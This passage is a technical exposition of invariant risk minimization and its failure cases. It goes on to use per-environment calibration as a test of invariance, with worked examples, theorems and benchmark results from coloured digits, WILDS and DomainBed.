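The same failure occurs with logistic loss. Suppose the digit is wrong in 5% of cases in both environments, and the colour is wrong in 10% of cases in one and 20% in the other. A predictor with raw scores of 4.98 when the features agree and 0.90 when they disagree has zero penalty in both environments. Its predicted probabilities are 0.993 and 0.712, but the true probabilities are 0.994 and 0.679 in the first environment and 0.987 and 0.826 in the second. If the colour is wrong 90% of the time in the test environment, the predictor's log risk is 0.52, compared with 0.44 for ERM and 0.20 for the digit alone. With logistic loss, solutions like this exist when the digit is wrong in fewer than about 7.7% of cases.

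A slightly richer classifier would rule out the error in the two-bit example. If the classifier could also add a multiple of f³, optimality would require the mean of f³(f − Y) to be zero as well. Because the output has only two sizes, both equations can hold only if the output is right for each size. A real network has far more distinct outputs, so errors at different outputs could still cancel even if the classifier could add a few such functions.

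### What happens in trained networks

Kamath and colleagues trained networks with squared error on coloured digits that had the flip rates of the two-bit example. IRMv1 had about the same test loss as ERM, so it lost its advantage but wasn't clearly worse. The failure was more apparent in a network that processes the digit and the colour separately, which is closer to the two-bit model. It was generally less apparent with logistic loss than with squared error.

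The exact condition is also fragile when the data are finite. Kamath and colleagues took three environments from which the scalar version recovers the digit predictor, then shifted the flip rates by at most half a percentage point to imitate sampling noise. After the shift, the exact scalar version could select only the constant 0. IRMv1 gave similar results with and without the noise for small λ, but abruptly switched to the constant as λ grew. A user therefore needs a λ that is large but not too large, and Kamath and colleagues know of no principled way to choose it.

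A small λ also has a drawback, since it can leave weight on unstable features. *From Objectives to What Models Learn* (Wang, He and Cui, 2026) studies a model in which each feature's weight is the product of two trained parameters, as in a small two-layer network. If the penalty contains quadratic terms in these parameters, a strong enough penalty sets the weight of an unstable feature to exactly zero. If its lowest-order terms are fourth-order, the weight shrinks but stays above zero at any finite strength. When f is small, the IRMv1 penalty is approximately the square of Eₑ[fY], which is fourth-order.

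IRM also improved little over ERM on natural data in a 2021 case study by Dranker and colleagues, as *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) reports. The study's task was natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* adds that the benefit of IRM depends on the sample size and on how common and how strong the misleading correlation is.

### How many environments does the linear case need?

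The two-bit failure persists with any number of environments. Other failures occur because there are too few environments, and these would remain with an unrestricted classifier. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020), in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*, analyse a model in which the label is −1 or +1 and the input mixes two groups of features. Given the label, both groups are normally distributed, but only the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. The means and variances of the environmental features differ between environments.

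Suppose the input is a linear mixture of these features and φ is linear. If there are more training environments than environmental features, then, apart from degenerate cases, every non-trivial solution of the IRM constraint uses only the invariant features. If there are no more environments than environmental features, and the means are linearly independent, some solution also uses the environmental features and has a strictly lower risk, so the IRM objective favors it. This holds for both logistic loss and 0-1 loss.

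In a small example of the construction, two environmental features each have variance 1. For label +1, their means are (2, 1) in one training environment and (1, 2) in the other, and for label −1 the signs are reversed. The sum s of the two features has mean 3 for label +1 and variance 2 in both environments, so it adds 3s to the log-odds of the label in each. The class probabilities given s are therefore the same in both, and even full IRM with cross-entropy would keep s. In a new environment with means (−2, −1) for label +1, s predicts the wrong label. A third training environment with means (2, 2) would exclude s, because the sum has mean 4 there.

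The sum s therefore behaves like the pseudo-invariant features described earlier. Rosenfeld and colleagues also show that, with too few environments, a solution can use only environmental features and still have a lower 0-1 risk than the best invariant predictor. Its risk is lower in any environment where its combination of environmental features separates the classes better than all the invariant features together.

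Arjovsky and colleagues had earlier given d − r + d/r as a sufficient number of environments for linear problems, where d is the dimension of the input and r is the rank of the representation. With 10 invariant and 990 environmental features, and a representation that keeps only the invariant ones, this formula gives 1,090 environments, while the theorem by Rosenfeld and colleagues requires 991, and few real datasets have that many.

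### A penalty close to zero

When the input is a non-linear mixture, Rosenfeld and colleagues construct a predictor that almost minimises the IRMv1 objective but uses environmental features in nearly every new case. They draw a ball around the mean of the environmental features for each combination of training environment and label. Inside the balls, φ outputs only invariant features. Outside them, it outputs all the features, and the classifier gives them the weights ERM would choose.

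For one choice of radius, the share of training cases outside the balls is at most about exp(−dₑ/8), where dₑ is the number of environmental features. With 200 such features, this is about one in 70 billion. The gradient penalty averages over all cases before squaring, so it scales with the square of this share, apart from factors that grow much more slowly. No realistic sample would reveal the difference between this predictor and the invariant one.

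In a test environment whose mean is far enough from all the training means, almost every case falls outside the balls, so the predictor behaves like ERM. If the environmental features there point to the wrong label strongly enough, its error rate exceeds 97.5% minus a small term. The theorem proves that such predictors exist, but does not show whether gradient descent finds them. It isn't specific to the scalar classifier or to a particular loss, because the training data barely constrain the output outside the balls.

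### Measuring the excess risk instead of the gradient

The gradient in this construction is small partly because the features that matter are almost always zero. Khezeli, Blaas and colleagues, in *On Invariance Penalties for Risk Minimization* (2021), propose IRMv2, which replaces the squared gradient with the excess risk. For squared error, they show that this penalty equals the shared linear classifier's risk minus that of the best linear classifier for the environment. This is the gap from the earlier section, with each environment's best classifier restricted to linear functions. The IRMv1 penalty can be much smaller than this gap when some outputs of φ hardly vary.

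IRMv2 therefore gives a penalty in the same units as the risk, but it doesn't restore the link to the class probabilities. In the two-bit example, 1 is already the best scale factor in both environments, so the excess risk of the misleading predictor is zero. In the construction with the balls, the excess risk is larger than the squared gradient but still tiny, because it comes only from the rare cases. For linear mixtures, Khezeli and colleagues prove that the environmental features are excluded if the training environments are sufficiently varied and outnumber those features. In small synthetic tests, IRMv2 was the only method that did better than guessing on a problem modelled on the cows and camels.

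### Extrapolating the penalty

*Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (Yoshida and Slavakis, 2025) addresses a different weakness. It proves that if the summed training risk is at most δ, the squared derivative in each environment is at most 2Lδ, where L measures how fast the derivative changes with the scale. A large network that fits the training labels almost perfectly therefore has an almost zero penalty, whichever features it uses. On coloured digits, the IRMv1 penalty approached zero late in training, but its test results remained worse than those of the methods the paper proposes.

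Yoshida and Slavakis's remedy is to imagine environments more extreme than the training ones. The risk in a mixture of two environments is the weighted average of their risks, and a negative weight on one of them extrapolates beyond the other. The squared derivative doesn't average in this way, so they square the derivative for each example and then take the mean. They either penalise the worst extrapolated mixture or add the variance of the new penalty across environments.

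This change further weakens the link to class probabilities, because the new penalty isn't zero for a calibrated predictor when the labels are noisy. With half the squared error, the penalty for one example is f²(f − Y)². In the two-bit example, the digit predictor is calibrated in both environments, but its mean penalty is 0.230 in each. The misleading predictor has mean penalties of 0.091 and 0.109, and the constant predictor 0 has none. The extrapolation favours the digit because its penalty is the same in both environments, but the digit has a lower total than the misleading predictor only if the weight on the variance exceeds about 3,000, or if the worst-case version allows weights below about −6.5.

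The method can still help in practice. In simulations with very similar training environments, the worst-case version reduced the error in the causal weights by up to 72% compared with IRMv1. On four image datasets, the variance version raised the average test accuracy of IRMv1 from 68.2% to 69.3%. ERM averaged 48.4%, but nearly all of the variance version's advantage over it came from two datasets with artificial colours. On PACS, which contains images in different styles such as photographs and sketches, ERM scored 76.7% and the variance version 75.9%. Yoshida and Slavakis also report slightly better calibration on average, although their penalty doesn't directly reward it.

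### Comparing the output given the label

Huh and Baidya reverse the condition. Where IRM keeps the mean label given the output the same across environments, their principle, which they call MRI, keeps the mean output given the label the same. The practical version, MRI-v1, minimises the average training risk subject to

Eₑ[f(X)·Y] = Eₑ′[f(X)·Y] for all training environments e and e′.

This constraint compares the environments directly, and for a linear predictor it is linear in the weights. In the two-bit example, the mean of fY is w₁a + w₂bₑ, which is the same in both environments only if w₂ = 0. The misleading predictor has means of 0.698 and 0.665, so it violates the constraint. The best remaining predictor is the digit predictor with output 0.8, which full IRM also selects. For linear problems, Huh and Baidya prove that MRI-v1 removes all the unstable features if the training environments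 outnumber those features and are varied enough.

But MRI-v1 can reject a predictor with the right class probabilities when the environments violate Huh and Baidya's assumption that the classes and the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment. At the two hospitals, the probability of pneumonia is 0.5 for a faint shadow and 0.9 for a dense one, but 50% of X-rays show a dense shadow at one hospital and 90% at the other. If f outputs the correct mean labels, 0 and 0.8, the mean of fY is 0.32 at the first hospital and 0.576 at the second, which violates the constraint. To satisfy it, f must output 0 for dense shadows, so MRI-v1 reports a probability of one half for every patient.

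MRI-v1 performs well when the assumption holds, and the experiments also show how accuracy can hide a failure of invariance. In one version of the coloured digits, the digit matched the label in 90% of images. The colour matched it in 100% of images in one training environment and 80% in the other, but in only 10% of test images. Huh and Baidya trained IRMv1 and MRI-v1 with an optimiser that enforces the constraints more exactly than a simple penalty does. Test accuracy was 91% for IRMv1 and 90% for MRI-v1, but their test log risks were 0.47 and 0.29. A network trained on data in which colour carried no information had a risk of 0.24. Any linear predictor that gives the digit more weight than the colour makes the same decisions as the digit alone, so it can have the best possible accuracy and still give the wrong probabilities. On two collections of natural photographs with little overlap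 between environments, neither method improved much on ERM.

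## Can calibration in every environment serve as a test of invariance?

The proofs so far concern the classifier with the lowest population risk. A trained network rarely reaches it, because the data are finite, the family of functions is limited and gradient descent finds only an approximate minimum. The network may still be calibrated, so that 80% of the cases to which it gives probability 0.8 are positive. Calibration is a much weaker condition than giving the right probability for every input, and we can estimate it by comparing outputs with labels. If we do so separately in each environment, we learn whether an output of 0.8 corresponds to the same fraction of positives in all of them.

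### Calibration without the lowest risk

Logistic regression is not calibrated in general, although the user guide of the software library scikit-learn says that it is by default because it minimises log loss. *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* (Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample. Two classes are equally common, and the input x is uniform between −3 and 1 for class 0 and between −1 and 3 for class 1. The true probability of class 1 is 0 below −1, one half between −1 and 1, and 1 above 1. Logistic regression fits an S-shaped curve to these three steps, and the best curve gives about 0.8 at x = 0.95, where the true probability is 0.5. Logistic regression could also predict 0.5 for every x, which would be perfectly calibrated but has a higher log loss.

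We could repair the curve afterwards by replacing every output between 0.19 and 0.81 with 0.5 and moving the others to 0 or 1. This would lower the loss and make the outputs calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues prove in general that, under a strictly proper loss, a predictor is perfectly calibrated exactly when no adjustment of its output lowers the expected loss. The argument is the one from the first section, with the output f(X) as the representation. The best adjustment replaces each output with the frequency of class 1 among the cases that received it.

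A network can't represent every adjustment, since some of them jump wildly between neighbouring outputs. The main theorem therefore allows only smooth ones, of the form f + η(f), where η changes by no more than its argument does. The post-processing gap is the largest reduction in expected squared error that such an adjustment can achieve. The smooth calibration error s is the largest value of E[(Y − f)·η(f)] over the functions η of this kind with values between −1 and 1. The theorem states that

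s² ≤ gap ≤ 2s.

The proof starts from the loss after an adjustment:

E[(Y − f − η)²] = E[(Y − f)²] − 2·E[(Y − f)·η] + E[η²].

The middle term is at most 2s in size and the last is never negative, so no adjustment lowers the loss by more than 2s. For the other inequality, we use sη as the adjustment, where η is the function that gives s. The middle term then lowers the loss by 2s² and the last adds at most s², so the loss falls by at least s². If an adjusted output falls outside the interval from 0 to 1, moving it to the nearer end doesn't increase the loss. For example, if no smooth adjustment lowers the squared error by more than 0.0001, the calibration error is at most 0.01.

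For cross-entropy, a tiny calibration error can come with an enormous gap. For example, always predicting 0 for an event that happens once in a million cases is almost perfectly calibrated, but its expected log loss is infinite. Błasiok and colleagues avoid this by adjusting the raw score, by at most 4. With s now measured on raw scores, the bounds become 2s² ≤ gap ≤ 4s, and the ordinary smooth calibration error is at most s. They prove similar bounds for a wide class of proper losses.

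This suggests why deep networks may be calibrated although they are far from the lowest risk. An extra layer or two can apply a smooth adjustment to the output, so if an adjustment would noticeably lower the loss, further training or a slightly deeper network should find it. This argument doesn't apply to logistic regression, which has no layers to add. Błasiok and colleagues present the argument as a heuristic, but they prove one version of it. Suppose that training minimises squared error plus λ times a measure of complexity, that the family of models includes every smooth adjustment of its members, and that an adjustment adds at most 1 to the complexity. The trained model's smooth calibration error is then at most √λ. *L2-Regularized Empirical Risk Minimization Guarantees Small Smooth Calibration Error* (2025) builds on the same gap to treat the common penalty on squared weights.

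### How well calibrated are trained networks?

The theorem is about the loss on the whole population, but training lowers the loss on a sample. A network that gives nearly probability 1 to every training label has no gap left on the training data, but on new data it is wrong more often than its confidence implies. Błasiok and colleagues use this to explain why image classifiers from around 2017, which fitted small datasets perfectly, were overconfident. With very large datasets, the training loss and the population loss are nearly equal.

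Experiments usually measure calibration by the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts predictions into bins by confidence, which is the probability given to the predicted class, and averages the difference between confidence and accuracy over the bins. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) reports the ECE of image classifiers of different generations on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. ConvNeXt, a recent model, had 86.2% accuracy and an ECE of 9.4 percentage points. The older Vision Transformer had 81.8% accuracy and an ECE of 3.8 points. The newer models were underconfident, unlike the classifiers of 2017. Label smoothing alone would make a model underconfident, since its minimiser is closer to equal probabilities than the true probabilities are.

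Temperature scaling, which divides all of a model's raw scores by a single fitted number, reduced ConvNeXt's ECE to 1.6 points. But it made calibration worse on heavily corrupted images, raising the ECE of the model EVA by 1.8 points at the second-highest level of corruption and by 3.4 at the highest. A model calibrated on one distribution may not be calibrated on another, so the test of invariance has to use several.

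Language models come closer to the ideal case, because their training data are huge and their loss is plain cross-entropy on the next token (a word or part of one). In *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models*, Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo (2026) fitted adjustments, from temperature scaling to a small neural network, to the outputs of 45 models trained only this way. The adjustments always lowered the log loss on new text by less than 0.34%. The ECE was between 0.4 and 1.6 points for the Pythia and Qwen models. The reductions in loss are a lower limit on the calibration error, since a better adjustment might lower the loss further.

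This calibration concerns tokens. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that a model can be calibrated about the next token and still give a high probability to a false statement, because false statements are often plausible continuations of a text. The later training that turns a language model into an assistant optimises a reward instead of a proper loss, and *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites several findings that this training harms calibration. In *BAS* (2026), the confidence of five models on a set of factual questions typically differed from their accuracy by 60 to 90 points. An adjustment fitted on a validation set reduced the gap to a few points.

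### From calibration to invariance

*On Calibration and Out-of-domain Generalization* (Wald, Feder and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how calibration can reveal an unstable feature. A classifier gives some patients at two hospitals a 0.9 probability of illness. If 85% of these patients are ill at one hospital and 95% at the other, whatever the classifier based this prediction on has a different relationship with illness at each hospital.

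They call a binary classifier f invariant if, for every output α, the frequency of label 1 among the cases with f(X) = α is the same in all training environments where α occurs. This is conditional invariance with f itself as the representation. Their Lemma 1 connects it to calibration in two steps:

- If f is calibrated in every training environment, it is invariant, because the frequency of label 1 at output α is α in all of them.
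- If f is invariant, some function g makes g(f) calibrated in every training environment, and the squared error of g(f) is no higher than that of f in any of them.

To prove the second, let g(α) be the shared frequency at output α. This is the conditional mean of the label in each environment, so it minimises the squared error there. The same argument works for every proper loss. An invariant classifier may therefore be miscalibrated, but only in the same way in every environment, so applying g to its output corrects it in all of them.

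The lemma replaces a condition on all possible classifiers with a comparison between outputs and labels. Because this test uses only the output, it shares a weakness of the IRM constraint. A network that identifies the hospital from its name on the X-ray can follow a different rule at each hospital and still pass. It passes even if the same outputs occur at several hospitals, as long as predictions made with probability 0.9, for example, are correct 90% of the time at each.

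### When calibration excludes unstable features

Wald, Feder and colleagues prove that under stronger assumptions calibration does exclude such features. They assume that the label is 1 with the same probability in every environment and that, given the label, all features follow normal distributions. The stable features have the same distributions in every environment, while the d unstable features have their own means and covariances in each. The classifier applies an invertible function, such as the logistic function, to a weighted sum of the features plus a constant. If it is calibrated in more than 2d training environments in general position, its weights on the unstable features are zero, so it is also calibrated in every other environment of this kind.

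The reason is that the weighted sum is also normal given the label. In environment e, the log-odds of label 1 rise with the weighted sum at the rate mₑ/vₑ, where mₑ is the difference between its means in the two classes and vₑ is its variance within each class. A classifier that is calibrated everywhere needs the same rate everywhere. If it gives weight to the unstable features, mₑ and vₑ both vary, so each environment adds an equation that these weights must satisfy. General position rules out nonzero weights on the unstable features that satisfy all the equations by coincidence. With more than 2d environments, such coincidences have probability zero if we draw the means and covariances at random.

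With fewer environments than the theorem requires, a classifier can be calibrated in every training environment and still use an unstable feature. In the earlier example, the class probabilities given the sum of the two environmental features were the same in both training environments, so a classifier that uses only the sum can be calibrated in both. The theorem would require five environments here.

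A second theorem covers regression where the outcome has stable causes whose distribution varies between environments. If the predicted mean and variance are calibrated in slightly more environments than there are features, the regressor's coefficients must be correct on the causes and zero on the effects.

Medical data can easily violate the requirement of a constant class frequency. Suppose a shadow on the X-ray is nine times as likely in patients with pneumonia as in others. The probability of pneumonia given a shadow is 0.9 at a hospital where half of the patients have the disease, and 0.5 at one where a tenth have it. No classifier based on the shadow alone is calibrated at both hospitals, even though pneumonia produces shadows in the same way at both. The theorems also assume unlimited data, and Wald, Feder and colleagues regard them more as motivation for their methods than as justification.

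### Three ways to use the test

The simplest method is model selection. Among trained models whose accuracy on validation data from the training environments exceeds a threshold, one chooses the model with the lowest average ECE across these environments.

One can also adjust a finished model with isotonic regression, which fits a non-decreasing function from outputs to observed frequencies. Wald, Feder and colleagues compare a "naive" version, which pools the validation data of all environments, with a "robust" version, which minimises the squared error in the worst environment. Neither version reverses the order of two outputs, so in a two-class problem the adjustment can improve accuracy only by moving the cut-off between the classes.

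The most ambitious method adds a calibration penalty called CLOvE (calibration loss over environments) to the training loss. For each pair of examples from the same environment, the penalty subtracts each example's confidence from its correctness (1 or 0), multiplies the two differences, and weights the product by how similar the two confidences are. If a model is overconfident at confidences near 0.9, pairs of such examples give positive products on average, which raises the penalty. The penalty's expected value is zero only if accuracy equals confidence at every confidence level in every environment.

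Errors at different outputs can cancel in the IRMv1 penalty but not in CLOvE, because CLOvE in effect tests every smooth adjustment. It therefore rejects the misleading predictor that the scalar version of IRM chose in the two-bit example. The table gives the average difference between reported and true probability, in percentage points, for each predictor in that example, next to its test error from the previous section.

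| Predictor | Calibration error, colour wrong in 20% | Calibration error, colour wrong in 25% | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digit only | 0 | 0 | 0.18 |
| ERM | 1.1 | 1.1 | 0.30 |
| IRM with a scalar classifier | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.38 |
| Always one half | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

Calibration error ranks the predictors correctly, except for the constant predictor. But the differences are small. An error of 1.1 points would be normal for a good language model, so the test needs large validation sets from each environment.

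### Results on coloured digits and WILDS

Wald, Feder and colleagues trained 100 models each with ERM, IRM and CLOvE on Colored MNIST, and measured the average ECE and the IRMv1 penalty in the training environments. The correlation with accuracy in the test environment was −0.92 for the average ECE and −0.59 for the IRMv1 penalty, so the average ECE was a much better guide to which models would generalise, at least for this kind of shift.

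WILDS is a collection of datasets with natural differences between environments. In FMoW, models classify satellite images by land use, and the score is accuracy in the worst region. In Camelyon17, models detect tumours in microscope images of tissue from a new hospital. In CivilComments, models classify online comments as toxic or not, and the score is accuracy across demographic groups. The table shows accuracy in per cent before and after each kind of calibration.

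| Dataset and original method | Original | Naive isotonic | Robust isotonic | CLOvE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FMoW, ERM | 32.6 | 33.1 | 37.2 | 44.2 |
| FMoW, IRM | 31.3 | 31.8 | 34.4 | 42.2 |
| Camelyon17, ERM | 66.7 | 71.2 | 71.2 | 75.8 |
| Camelyon17, IRM | 70.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 74.0 |
| CivilComments, ERM | 63.7 | 77.0 | 79.0 | 80.4 |
| CivilComments, IRM | 40.6 | 69.0 | 68.9 | 68.5 |

The gains over the original models are large, but not all of them come from comparing environments. Naive calibration, which pools the environments, accounts for most of the improvement on CivilComments and does as well as the robust version on Camelyon17. FMoW is the only dataset where naive calibration achieves almost nothing while the methods that separate environments add 3 to 12 points. The Camelyon17 results are also noisy, since the original ERM model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 14 points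 over four runs.

On PovertyMap, a regression task of predicting wealth from satellite images, the robust version raised the correlation between predicted and true wealth in unseen countries from 0.735 to 0.815 for IRM, but only from 0.832 to 0.834 for ERM.

*Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) later reported a large gain on Camelyon with a different approach, which pulls together the representations of images of the same class from different environments. The method's worst-case accuracy was 90.9%, compared with 68.3% for ERM with a pre-trained network. On iWildCam, a dataset of wildlife camera photographs, the method scored 32.7 and ERM scored 31.3, so a gain on one WILDS dataset is weak evidence of a similar gain on another.

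### Why a constant predictor passes

If a disease has the same frequency in every training environment, a predictor that reports this frequency for every patient is calibrated in all of them, because its single output matches how often the disease occurs among the patients who receive it. This predictor also satisfies the IRM constraint, as an earlier section explained. If the frequency differs between environments, the constant predictor fails the test, but a useful predictor may fail it too, as the shadow example showed.

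For log loss, we can separate what calibration measures from what it leaves out. The risk of f is

E[KL(p(f) ‖ f)] + H(Y | f(X)),

where p(f) is the vector of true class probabilities given the output. The first term is the calibration error, and adjusting the output can remove it. The second is the uncertainty about the label that remains when we know the output. On the coloured digits, the constant predictor and the digit predictor both have a calibration error of zero, but the remaining uncertainty is 0.693 nats for the constant and 0.562 for the digit. Similarly, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues note that a language model that ignores the context and always reports the overall frequency of each token is fully calibrated.

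Wald, Feder and colleagues call CLOvE a proper scoring rule because it is zero exactly for calibrated classifiers. But classifiers other than the true probabilities also minimise it, so it isn't strictly proper in the sense used here. Training must therefore combine CLOvE with a loss such as cross-entropy, and model selection needs the threshold on accuracy.

Without the threshold, choosing a network by its calibration can select an untrained one, as Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization*. They saved 51 versions of each network during training, in 540 runs with ERM, IRM, V-REx and two other methods, and chose between the versions by their calibration in the training environments. On OfficeHome, which has 65 classes of everyday objects, choosing by ECE alone selected the untrained network in 94.4% of runs. Its accuracy in the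 new environment was 2.55%. An untrained network has a low ECE because it spreads its probability almost evenly over the classes, so its low confidence roughly matches its low accuracy. Choosing by log loss avoided this problem, because log loss also includes the remaining uncertainty about the class.

Liu and colleagues then considered only versions within half a percentage point of the best accuracy in the training environments, and ranked these by a mixture of log loss and calibration error. They squared the gap in the calibration error, which makes their calibration figures smaller than ordinary ECE. On the 360 runs they had not used to design the rule, the average log loss in the new environment fell by 0.030 compared with choosing by accuracy alone. Accuracy rose by 0.21 points, but the 95% interval ran from −0.06 to 0.50. Across all 540 runs, 14% of the choices lost at least one point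 of accuracy. Calibration thus helped improve the probabilities more than it helped find models that classify better in new environments.

The metric has the same weakness outside this setting. According to *Calibration in One Go* (2026), a predictor that always outputs its average confidence can beat standard calibration methods on the usual metrics.

Multicalibration requires calibration on many overlapping groups of cases at once, rather than on a fixed list of environments. *Bridging Multicalibration and Out-of-distribution Generalization Beyond Covariate Shift* (2024) shows that the result depends on the choice of groups. The true conditional mean always passes if the groups depend only on the input, but if they may also depend on the label, there may be no predictor that passes. Some families of such groups ensure the accuracy of the best predictor on a representation, others ensure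 its invariance, and combining them balances the two. A well-chosen family could therefore exclude the constant predictor, which separate tests in each environment cannot do.

### Judging IRM variants by their calibration

*Towards Understanding Variants of Invariant Risk Minimization through the Lens of Calibration* (Yoshida and Naganuma, 2024) uses calibration to compare practical versions of IRM. Because an invariant classifier may be miscalibrated in the same way in every environment, the paper measures how much the ECE varies between environments. It compares ERM with five IRM variants on rotated digits and two image collections, PACS and VLCS, with training stopped at a point where the methods had similar accuracy in the test environment. The table shows averages over the three datasets.

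| Method | Test accuracy (%) | Variance of ECE across environments |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.4 | 13.4 |
| IRMv1 | 78.1 | 31.1 |
| IB-IRM | 76.8 | 9.4 |
| Bayesian IRM | 75.0 | 20.2 |
| IRM Game | 76.7 | 9.2 |
| PAIR | 75.5 | 17.0 |

IB-IRM adds a penalty on how much the representation varies, to discourage redundant features. Yoshida and Naganuma conclude that it comes closest to the aim of IRM, although IRM Game, which trains a separate classifier for each environment and combines them, has a slightly lower average. IRMv1 was the most accurate method on average but had more than twice the variance of ERM. On Colored MNIST, by contrast, IRMv1 and three variants had similar calibration in the training and test environments, while ERM was much worse calibrated in the test environment.

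However, equal ECE is a weaker condition than invariance. In the two-hospital example, the classifier is 5 points overconfident at one hospital and 5 points underconfident at the other, so its ECE is the same at both even though the same output means different things. Yoshida and Naganuma rule this out by assuming that networks are overconfident everywhere, but this no longer holds for the newer image classifiers that Hekler and colleagues measured. Comparing accuracy at each level of confidence would be a better test than comparing the two ECEs.

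### Fitting the training data perfectly

Like the IRMv1 penalty, a calibration penalty becomes uninformative when a network fits its training labels perfectly, because it is then zero whichever features the network uses. *Malign Overfitting* (Wald, Yona and colleagues, 2022) proves that fitting the training labels perfectly can also prevent a classifier from being invariant.

They consider two training environments and linear classifiers. The input contains a core signal that always agrees with the label, a spurious signal whose strength and direction θ (between −1 and 1) depend on the environment, and noise. There are more dimensions than training examples. A classifier interpolates if it separates all training examples by some positive margin, which can be tiny. Its robust error is its worst error rate over all θ. For suitable signal strengths and a high enough dimension, three statements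 hold, each with a probability of at least 99%:

- a simple method that doesn't interpolate achieves a robust error as low as we like;
- interpolating classifiers are easy to find;
- every method that interpolates has a robust error of at least one half.

A classifier that uses only the core signal would also interpolate, so good interpolating classifiers exist, but the data don't contain enough information to find them.

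Their simulations show how this happens. The spurious signal agrees with the label in environment 1, which has 800 examples, and is absent from environment 2, which has 100. A classifier that averages the examples of environment 2 alone picks up only the core signal and noise. But in very high dimensions the examples are almost at right angles to one another, so a classifier can fit an example only by giving that example weight. To fit all 900, it must give weight to the 800 from environment 1, whose shared spurious signal adds up. Once the classifier responds to the spurious signal at least as strongly as to the core signal, some value of θ makes the two cancel, and the error reaches one half.

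The successful method first fits one classifier per environment on half of the data, then uses the other half to choose two weights for combining them, subject to an invariance constraint. Because it has only two weights to choose, it can't overfit the constraint. In the simulations, IRMv1, V-REx and three other methods beat ERM in low dimensions. As the dimension grew, they fitted the training data perfectly and their robust accuracy approached that of ERM, while the two-stage method kept its advantage.

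The theorem covers linear models with a spurious signal that is strong relative to the core signal, so it doesn't imply that every large network fails. It does support measuring invariance on data the model has not fitted. The isotonic methods do this, which may be part of why such simple adjustments help.

### When does ERM suffice?

In 2020 Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz published DomainBed, a benchmark that tests methods on image collections with one environment held out. According to *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026), their comparison of 14 methods on seven datasets showed that most earlier improvements came from inconsistent test procedures, and that carefully trained ERM was hard to beat under equal conditions.

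Recent results mostly agree when researchers train the whole network. In *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026), a new method improved average accuracy on PACS by about 2 points when the pre-trained part of the network stayed fixed. When the whole network was trained, accuracy on photographs was 95.1% for ERM, 95.2% for IRM and 95.0% for the new method. The benchmarks may also have become too easy. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) finds that the environments in each standard benchmark lie close together for CLIP, a large model trained on images with captions, and suggests that CLIP may have seen similar images in training.

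Another explanation comes from the sample-size theory in *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?* (Ahuja, Wang and colleagues, 2020). Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs varies but the expected label given the full input doesn't. ERM and IRM then have the same solution with unlimited data, provided the model family contains it. The bounds on the number of examples they need are also nearly equal. With a million candidate models and a 5% chance of failure, the bound for IRM is about 4% higher when the accuracy of the risk estimate is the limiting factor in both.

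In the other kind of shift, some features are effects of the label or share a hidden cause with it. ERM uses these unstable features no matter how much data it has. For linear and polynomial models, Ahuja and colleagues prove that an approximate version of IRM comes within order √ε of the right predictor, using a number of examples that grows as 1/ε². The number of environments must grow with the input dimension, and for polynomials of degree p it grows as the dimension to the power p.

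The experiments testing this used four versions of the coloured digits, with between 1,000 and 60,000 training examples. In the covariate-shift version, the digit alone determines the label, and the experimenters link the label to colour by choosing which images to include. ERM and IRM had similar test errors there at every sample size. IRM was clearly better in the original version, where the colour depends on the label, and in the other two versions, which have a hidden common cause. But when the hidden cause was the only source of the link between colour and label, IRM's error rate was still 45%, only slightly better than guessing, compared with 70% for ERM.

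Ahuja and colleagues remark that many datasets, such as images labelled by people, may contain no effects of the label. An annotator labels a drawing of a dog the same way as a photograph of one, so the class probabilities given the full image agree across environments. More data or a better network would then also correct any error in ERM that IRM could correct.
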